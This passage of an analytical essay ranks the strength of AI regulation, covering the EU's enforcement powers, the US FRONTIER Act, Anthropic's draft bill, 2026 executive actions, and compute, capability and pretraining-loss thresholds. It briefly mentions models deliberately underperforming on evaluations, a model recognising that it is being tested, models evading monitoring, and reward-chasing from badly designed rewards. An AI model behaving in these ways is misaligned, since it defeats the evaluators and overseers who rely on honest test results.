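An authority that keeps every power it had and gains another has become stronger on paper. This test works better than ranking the powers to demand information, inspect or test a model, impose fines and block a model from the market on a single scale, since a regulator might be able to fine a company without being able to inspect it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has powers of all four kinds over general-purpose AI models. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information. The powers apply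 to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

Fines can be hard to rank even though they are numbers. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most duties, which can be higher or lower than the European maximum. The table compares the two for one violation, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

| Developer's yearly turnover | EU maximum | Days until the FRONTIER maximum matches it |
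| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 15 million | 15 |
| 10 billion | 300 million | 300 |
| 50 billion | 1.5 billion | 1,500 |

The American fine would be higher for a small company or a violation that lasts for years, while the European fine would be far higher for a very large company that breaks the rules for a month. A government that switched from one formula to the other would therefore raise the maximum fine for some offenders and lower it for others.

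### Powers in use

An enforcement power deters very little if nobody uses it. In the invented revision from the beginning, parliament cut the maximum fine from 6 percent of revenue to 2 percent. Suppose the old regulator caught one violation in twenty, and the new outside laboratories help it catch one in four. The average fine per violation, caught or not, then rises from at most 0.3 percent of revenue (6 percent × 1/20) to at most 0.5 percent (2 percent × 1/4), even though the maximum fine fell by two thirds. Companies do not weigh fines this coolly, however, and a very large fine may frighten directors even if it is unlikely.

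Enforcement needs two rankings, one for the authority's legal powers and another for its capacity to use them and its actual use of them. Budget and qualified staff are the easiest parts of the second to compare. Cases are harder to interpret, because a year without fines could mean that developers complied, that the regulator was inactive, or that it resolved everything informally. The number of information requests and inspections is a better guide, because an active regulator carries them out even when everyone complies.

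The FRONTIER Act shows how far the two rankings can differ. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft by the same sponsors. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the jobs the bill gives to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans and for licensing evaluators, and would then grant the licences and review incident reports. The bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money or special hiring. The earlier draft gave most of these tasks to an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the usual civil-service scale.

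The same revision strengthened some other parts of the bill and weakened others. The earlier draft applied a revenue threshold even to the basic category of frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The FRONTIER Act has no such threshold, so its basic reporting duties also reach small companies. But it drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protection, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that draft's "best-thought-out provision". An employee could still report a danger through the bill's confidential channel, but could then be fired for it. Bommasani and colleagues treat such protections as a key source of information about AI companies. Without them, a regulator with no budget for inspections would learn even less.

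In the EU, too, powers can exist before the rules for using them are complete. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the Commission further powers over certain AI systems, but in November the procedural rules for those cases were still a draft. The Future of Life Institute commented on that draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

### Blocking a model by order or through a court

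Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most over who can stop a dangerous model. Their definitions of "dangerous" are fairly close, since both require an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of about $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from California law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model suspended or restricted, and the order would bind the developer on receipt. It could cover training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with supporting facts and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Developers would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. Once an order was issued, they could demand a quick hearing,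 where the Secretary would have to justify it, and could challenge it in federal court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to court to block a model. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. If so, blocking powers would be weaker under the draft than with no federal statute.

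Both bills involve judges, so the main difference is whether the model stays on the market during the dispute. Suppose a case takes three weeks. If the Secretary can order the model off the market first, the company and its users lose three weeks if the order was a mistake. If the department must go to court first, the model keeps running, and the danger lasts three weeks longer if the department was right. If a mistaken block costs $2 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, blocking first has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of disaster during those weeks exceeds about 2 percent (2 divided by 102). A judge who required proof that disaster was more likely than not would refuse the order in nearly all such cases.

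Anthropic has defended the court's role. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Cimino wants courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, and accepts that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replies that under workplace law the government can get a temporary order without even notifying the employer, so in practice the hazard stops before the case is argued, and adds that some mistakes with advanced AI would be impossible to undo.

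That exchange suggests that it is better to rank enforcement powers by how soon a block takes effect, how much proof it needs and what the decision-maker has to weigh than to rank regulators above courts. A court that could issue a temporary order within hours, on the department's evidence alone, would protect people about as well as an order from the Secretary, and would make it harder for a minister to punish a company out of spite. Anthropic's current draft scores low on all three criteria.

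Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but says it has better provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Neither bill is therefore stronger in every part, and the critics' verdict depends on giving more weight to evaluators and blocking powers. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, which it admits was "not precise enough".

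### American policy from 2023 to 2026

US federal policy changed direction several times in three years, mostly without new legislation. The table leaves out state laws such as SB 53.

| Date | Who is covered | Testing | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers report their own results | Duty to report |
| January 2025 | Nobody | None | None |
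| 2 June 2026 | Models the government designates in secret | Government access before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | None required | Export controls |
| 29 September 2026 | Companies that sign | Outside auditors | Voluntary |

President Trump's cancellation of the 2023 order clearly weakened the policy. It removed the duty to report without replacing it, which narrowed the policy's scope and weakened both testing and enforcement. Anyone applying a no-backsliding rule would have spotted this immediately.

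The executive order of June 2026 is much harder to rank. As described in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the National Security Agency assesses a model's ability in cyber operations and decides, by a classified procedure, whether it is a "covered frontier model". The government then gets access to the model for 30 days before the developer shares it with "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. The original plan was for 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

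The new policy is stronger than the empty policy of 2025. Compared with the 2023 order, it is stronger on who does the testing but weaker on legal force, since a developer may decline. Nobody outside the government can rank its scope, because that requires checking whether one policy covers every model the other does, and the new policy's list is secret. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

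On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used other means to restrict AI models. The Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not risk serving a foreign user by accident. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI had been preparing an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. The broad launch had to wait until July, when the administration gave what the news site Axios called a "green light".

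The most recent step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards those auditors may have to apply are settled. The Accord ranks above the 2023 order on who does the checking but below it on legal force. It also doesn't cover companies outside these six, any of which could build the most dangerous model of 2027.

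### Whether informal pressure counts

The June order says it authorises no mandatory licensing, but several analysts think licensing resulted anyway. In August, Conner argued in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that export controls on one company act as a threat to all the others, so OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

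Such pressure can reasonably be counted as strength, because it kept two leading models off the market for more than two weeks and delayed a third, which the 2023 order never did. Conner considers that order's demands on companies small by comparison. Some people in the industry seem to agree. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) found them longing for Biden-style regulation. If strength means how much a policy constrains developers, the unwritten policy of summer 2026 was the country's strongest up to that point.

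But constraining developers does not necessarily protect the public. Nobody has published the standard a model must meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials held models back because the models were dangerous or because their developers had annoyed the government. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same methods to favour one company over its competitor. Just Security expects the arrangement to suit the largest developers, who can become trusted partners and help write the rules, while smaller firms struggle to catch up. It also doubts that courts would allow compulsory licensing without a statute.

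Informal pressure poses a more practical problem for a no-backsliding rule, because it has no text and no starting date. A government can end it by stopping the phone calls, and the other parties might not find out for a year. If they had given the country credit for that pressure, they could not show that the country had gone backwards.

It seems better to assess the American case in two parts. Export controls rest on published law, so they belong among the government's legal powers, and the events of June are evidence that it is willing to use them. The request to OpenAI shows how the government behaves but gives other countries nothing to hold it to, so it should not count as a commitment. As a result, a country that stops dangerous models through informal pressure on companies could rank below one with a well-written statute that nobody enforces, unless reviewers give what governments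 have done as much weight as what their laws say.

Whether to count informal pressure would matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Someone who counts informal pressure could call that a weakening, since officials would have to give written reasons and face a judge. The written powers alone would be stronger, because the United States would gain its first blocking power designed for AI.

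## How thresholds change their effect while their wording stays the same

The models that a compute threshold covers change over time, so knowing that 10^25 operations is lower than 10^26 is not enough to rank two policies. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, so a model that once took 10^25 operations to train might take a tenth of that two years later. A law with a threshold of 10^25 would then no longer cover such a model, even though nobody had amended it.

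### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Effective compute combines the two in one quantity:

E = C × A(t)

Here C is the training compute a developer used, and A(t) is how many times more efficient training methods are in year t than in a reference year. If A(t) is 5, a run of 10^25 operations produces a model about as capable as one that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations in the reference year.

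Suppose legislators chose a threshold T0 in the reference year because models above it had worrying abilities. In year t, a model reaches the same effective compute when C × A(t) = T0, so the threshold that would still catch models with those abilities is T0/A(t).

If efficiency improves by the same factor g every year, A(t) is g^t after t years. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and about three years have passed since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If efficiency triples every year, A is 27, and the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering models of the same capability. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, A is 216, and the threshold would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

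Leaving the number unchanged has the opposite effect. After three years at the slower rate, a threshold of 10^25 operations covers only models that would have taken at least 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train in the reference year. At the faster rate, that figure is 2.2 × 10^27. In the invented revision, parliament had to vote to raise its threshold tenfold, but leaving it unchanged for 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one, would have loosened the rule just as much. Because training runs have also grown, the number of covered models can rise even as more models with the abilities that first caused concern fall below the threshold.

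### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Nobody can observe A(t) directly, so researchers estimate it by comparing how much training equally capable models from different years took. Published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The table applies four rates from that range to a threshold of 10^25 over three years. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example take about twelve days to reach 10^25, and the last column shows how long they would need to reach the new threshold.

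| Yearly gain | Gain over three years | Equivalent threshold | Time to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10 hours |
| 6 times | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 77 minutes |
| 16 times | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4 minutes |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 5 seconds |

The lowest rate comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns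 to predict text, so it missed any gains from later phases.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the sixfold rate by comparing models' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Researchers run these tests on finished models, so the scores also reflect improvements in later training. That would help explain why the estimate is higher, though Ho and colleagues call it broadly consistent with earlier work.

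The rates of 16 and 60 come from an analysis of "catch-up" progress in models released between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls once some developer has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analyst fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

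Critics objected that the individual trends ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000, which suggests an unreliable method. They suspected that two models whose developers had made up for weak methods with a lot of compute were responsible for the result. Without those two, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so that objection was only partly right. Newer models may also score well because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Some newer models also do more computation when people use them, so part of the apparent saving is computation moved from training to use. The analyst also had little trust in the exact figures and expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Even one of the critics thought 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

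The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a threshold meant to cover every model with a certain ability, because it includes what followers gain by copying a leader, and a copied ability can do as much damage as an original one. For a policy aimed only at the few leading developers, the rate at which those developers improve their own methods is more useful.

The formula also treats A(t) as equal for runs of every size, but many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented figures for a technique that saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The threshold therefore needs to fall by less than the formula implies. Suppose the gain over three years is 27 at 10^25 operations but only 10 at 10^24. A run of 10^24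 then has an effective compute of 10^25, so the threshold needs to fall only to 10^24, rather than to the 3.7 × 10^23 that the formula gives.

The highest and lowest thresholds in the table differ by a factor of 8,000, and with that much uncertainty it would be unwise to write the formula into a treaty. If the rate is 60 times a year, a single chip could reach the equivalent threshold in 13 hours, and Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Under every estimate, though, an unchanged threshold gets worse at catching models with a given capability, and an ordinal comparison needs only the direction of the change.

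### What training compute leaves out

Lowering the number is probably not a sufficient correction, because developers improve more than their pretraining. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains why in an article written with Google DeepMind staff. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, much of the progress has come from other sources.

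A threshold that adds up all training operations gives the same weight to pretraining and post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Developers use it to teach models to reason step by step. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by adding such training. The added compute was likely less than a tenth of what pretraining had used, but the score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

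In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the student itself. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and sells a student trained with 6 × 10^24. A law that covers only publicly sold models trained with more than 10^25 operations would miss both. If the law also covered internal models, it would apply to the teacher but still miss the student the public uses.

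Developers also use models to write training material for other models and to grade answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating artificial text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts the compute used to generate such text towards its threshold, unlike President Biden's order, but the compute used to grade answers is usually not counted. A developer can therefore lower its official total by moving work into a category the law leaves out.

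A model may also become more capable after training if it can search the web, run code, or spend more time on a problem. Ansari found that the EU and American thresholds, and the comparable British benchmarks, do not cover computation at the time of use. A model that was harmless when a regulator classified it could therefore become dangerous without further training if somebody gives it better tools.

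Compute thresholds can still be useful as a filter. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where spending is highest, so a threshold may keep working for some time if someone regularly checks which models it misses.

### Most new Claude models fall below 10^26

A threshold based on training compute can miss highly capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures.

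机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. It also reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. Total compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because developers need a lot of it to run experiments and generate synthetic data. This gives some support to regulating organisations instead of single models, an option Epoch AI mentions, because a company can shrink one training run more easily than its total compute.

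Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss highly capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is more believable because companies rarely volunteer for more regulation than their rivals would face.

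"Most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. If even one did, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under SB 53. But a duty that applied only to individual models above the threshold would miss most of what the company released that year. The figure reportedly includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving that out.

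### Measuring ability directly

More efficient training doesn't weaken a capability threshold, because the rule covers any model that reaches the specified ability, however little compute it took. But someone has to measure that ability, and a legislator can't write "dangerously capable" into law as a number without choosing a test.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The European Commission asked outside experts to design a way to measure these capabilities. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores on several benchmarks of general ability, such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming. They weight the benchmarks using principal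 components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. Because strong models tend to do well on all the benchmarks and weak ones badly, this combination roughly measures general ability. A benchmark gets a large weight if its scores follow that pattern closely.

The enforcement authority would then choose a reference model, whose combined score would help set the threshold. A group of experts from several disciplines would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the authority would update the method every six months. The proposal also includes measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming.

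The updates are necessary because benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results. A threshold based on MMLU alone could no longer distinguish a very good model from a far better one.

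Ho and colleagues designed a way around this that joins many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and that

score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and α shows how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With α at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, of which there were 1,324 for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable numbers if other models link their tests.

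Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The list published with its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, because these two models fix the scale. Other scores are estimates. Gemini 3 Pro has 154 points, with a margin from about 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the best models were gaining about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, Gemini 3 Pro's margin covers nearly five months of progress. A regulator that set a legal threshold on the index would have many borderline cases.

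A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. A model could be below the threshold overall and above it in the one skill that worries the regulator, such as breaking into computer networks. Setting a separate threshold for each danger would catch that model, but each threshold would need its own tests.

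### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking pretraining loss, a measure that stays useful over time (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. At each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50 percent.

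Developers would agree on a limit on loss, and none would train past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Loss is useful for this because it can keep falling long after models have mastered ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also give them warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but cannot say which.

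*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. Reaching 0.70 from there would have taken about seventeen months at the old pace but would take two and a half months at the new one.

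Kaplan considers loss useful for research but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. The table combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
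| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is far more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, barely differ on this measure. A government that had adopted a loss limit in 2023 would have seen the measure hardly change while models improved enormously.

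Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how training winds down, or use a different training objective, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so nobody would complain. A company that wants a lower score on a capability index, by contrast, has to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

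A third objection, about safety, is that a limit on improving pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic gave four recent models the same kind of automated audit for bad behaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side, because models with lower loss can do more without the written reasoning that developers rely on to monitor them.

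Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.72. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree to measure it on the same text. Each now uses its own, and OpenAI's comes from its private code.

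Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators from outside organizations would work inside the companies to check the results. This combination is probably harder to cheat than any single number, but it gives a regulator more measures that can change.

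### How the line moves unannounced

A government can change the effect of a policy that uses a capability threshold by changing the tests, without changing the legal text. For example, a regulator might combine two benchmarks with equal weights and cover every model that scores at least as high as a reference model. A small change to the tests could then change which models are covered.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
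| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
| New model | 70 | 48 | 59 | 56.8 |

With equal weights, the law does not cover the new model, but it would if the regulator recalculated the weights and programming counted for a little more. This can happen without bad intent under the Commission experts' method, because the weights come from the scores of existing models and can shift as new models arrive.

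Replacing the reference model can have a much larger effect. On Epoch AI's list, the original GPT-4 has 126 points, DeepSeek-R1 has 139 and o3 has 147. If a regulator replaced GPT-4 as its reference with GPT-5, which has 150, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 would both fall below the threshold, although neither had become less capable. The regulator could still say it was following the AI Act, whose definition refers to the most advanced models. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the policy no longer covers every model with a certain ability.

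A threshold's effect can also depend on which version of an index is used. According to a set of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks when it adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's o3 has 149 points on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch AI's. If a law set its threshold at 148 without naming the version, it would be unclear whether o3 was covered.

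A change in test effort is the hardest of these to notice because it appears only in the regulator's budget. Testers get better results from a model when they give it good tools, refine their instructions and let it work for longer. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high effort for this reason. Effort was also uneven in Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them. If a regulator cuts its testing team from forty people to ten, it may find fewer dangerous abilities. Fewer models would then cross the threshold, which weakens the policy just as raising the threshold would.

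A no-backsliding rule could address most of this by treating the test procedure as part of the policy. The baseline would include the benchmarks and their weights, the reference model, and the tools and time that testers must give each model. Freezing all of these would make the tests useless within a year or two, so regulators need permission to change them. When they do, they could run the old and new procedures on the same models and publish the names of those that the law starts or stops covering. Statistical offices do something similar when they change the basket of goods used to measure inflation and price both baskets for a while. This would require some extra testing, but the other parties could debate a list of affected models instead of a table of weights.

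## Whether raising a compute threshold is recalibration or regression

An unchanged compute threshold misses more and more of the models with a given ability, but the debate in the EU is about raising the threshold. France and Germany have pressed for a higher figure than the AI Act's 10^25 operations, and a study written for the European Commission recommends 10^26. Under a no-backsliding rule, the other parties would have to decide whether such a change is regression or recalibration, which keeps the threshold serving its purpose as well as before.

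### The argument for raising

The usual argument for raising the threshold is that legislators chose 10^25 in 2023 to catch the most advanced models, but chips have since become cheaper and training methods have improved. Dozens of models now exceed the figure, and many of them are ordinary by current standards. On this view, the figure is out of date and should go up.

Cheaper chips do not by themselves justify raising a compute threshold. They let more companies afford a training run of 10^25 operations, but they do not make the resulting models any weaker. If ten companies can train such a model where only one could before, there are more equally capable models to worry about.

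Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a smaller training run now produces a model as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023. Barnett argues that under a treaty banning training above a set amount of compute, governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

Most of the argument's appeal comes from the word "ordinary". A model can become ordinary because better ones exist, without becoming any safer, so the case for exempting it needs another premise. That premise could be that the rule was only ever meant for the few most advanced models at any given time, that society has adapted so that abilities which were dangerous in 2023 no longer are, or that the regulator is unable to assess so many models.

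These premises need different kinds of support. Whether the rule targets only the frontier is a question about the law's purpose. The claim about adaptation is empirical and needs evidence. The regulator's capacity depends largely on the government's budget.

### The study for the European Commission

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) makes the most detailed case for raising the EU's figure. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which had assembled a pool of 15 outside experts. The advice is the authors' own and does not bind the Commission.

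Three factors that change over time can affect where a compute threshold should be set. As algorithms become more efficient, the threshold has to fall to keep covering models with the same abilities. Society also adapts, as people build defences and newer models help protect against older ones, and this may justify a higher threshold. Limited capacity to assess models also favours a higher threshold, because any reduction would bring many more models under the rule.

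Erben and colleagues would resolve the conflict by using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which they think becomes harder as methods improve. The present threshold of 10^25 catches too many models for that purpose, including some from earlier generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks", so they recommend 10^26.

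The threshold would then keep changing. Training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months should allow for a doubling. The authority would review it twice a year with technical experts, looking at how many models it catches, how much recent models have gained in ability, and the evidence on efficiency. Because a training run takes two to six months, the authority would also publish forecasts of the threshold so that a change would not surprise developers halfway through a run. The paper leans towards giving this work to a permanent body with its own experts, which could respond to a breakthrough between reviews.

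Another option is to set the threshold by a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. It would adjust automatically, but developers could not plan around it, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. It could also exempt developers whose models had become no safer. If one company used 10^28 operations on a single run, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and every competitor below that would be exempt.

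Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. When abilities that once took an enormous training run spread to smaller ones, they would use other regulatory tools first, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. They describe two developments that would undermine this plan. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, which would make compute useless as a sign of ability. Or efficiency might improve faster than training runs grow, and then the threshold would have to come down, perhaps with a cut-off date to exclude old models. In 2025 they saw no sign that post-training had broken the link between compute and ability. They believed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but stressed that the measurements were uncertain. They added that they would probably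 have given different advice a year earlier.

Erben and colleagues list the threshold's purpose as an open question. It could give regulators early warning by catching the first models to reach a new scale, or it could cover every model at a fixed level of capability. But they assume the first purpose when they advise raising the threshold, since they acknowledge that the second would require lowering it.

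### What each purpose does to the number

The choice of purpose makes a large difference within a few years. The table starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In one column, the threshold grows by a factor of 4.5 each year to match the growth in frontier training compute. In the next, it falls to a third of its value each year so that it keeps covering models of the same capability. This assumes that efficiency triples every year, which is about the slowest published estimate.

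| Years | Follows the frontier | Follows fixed capability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
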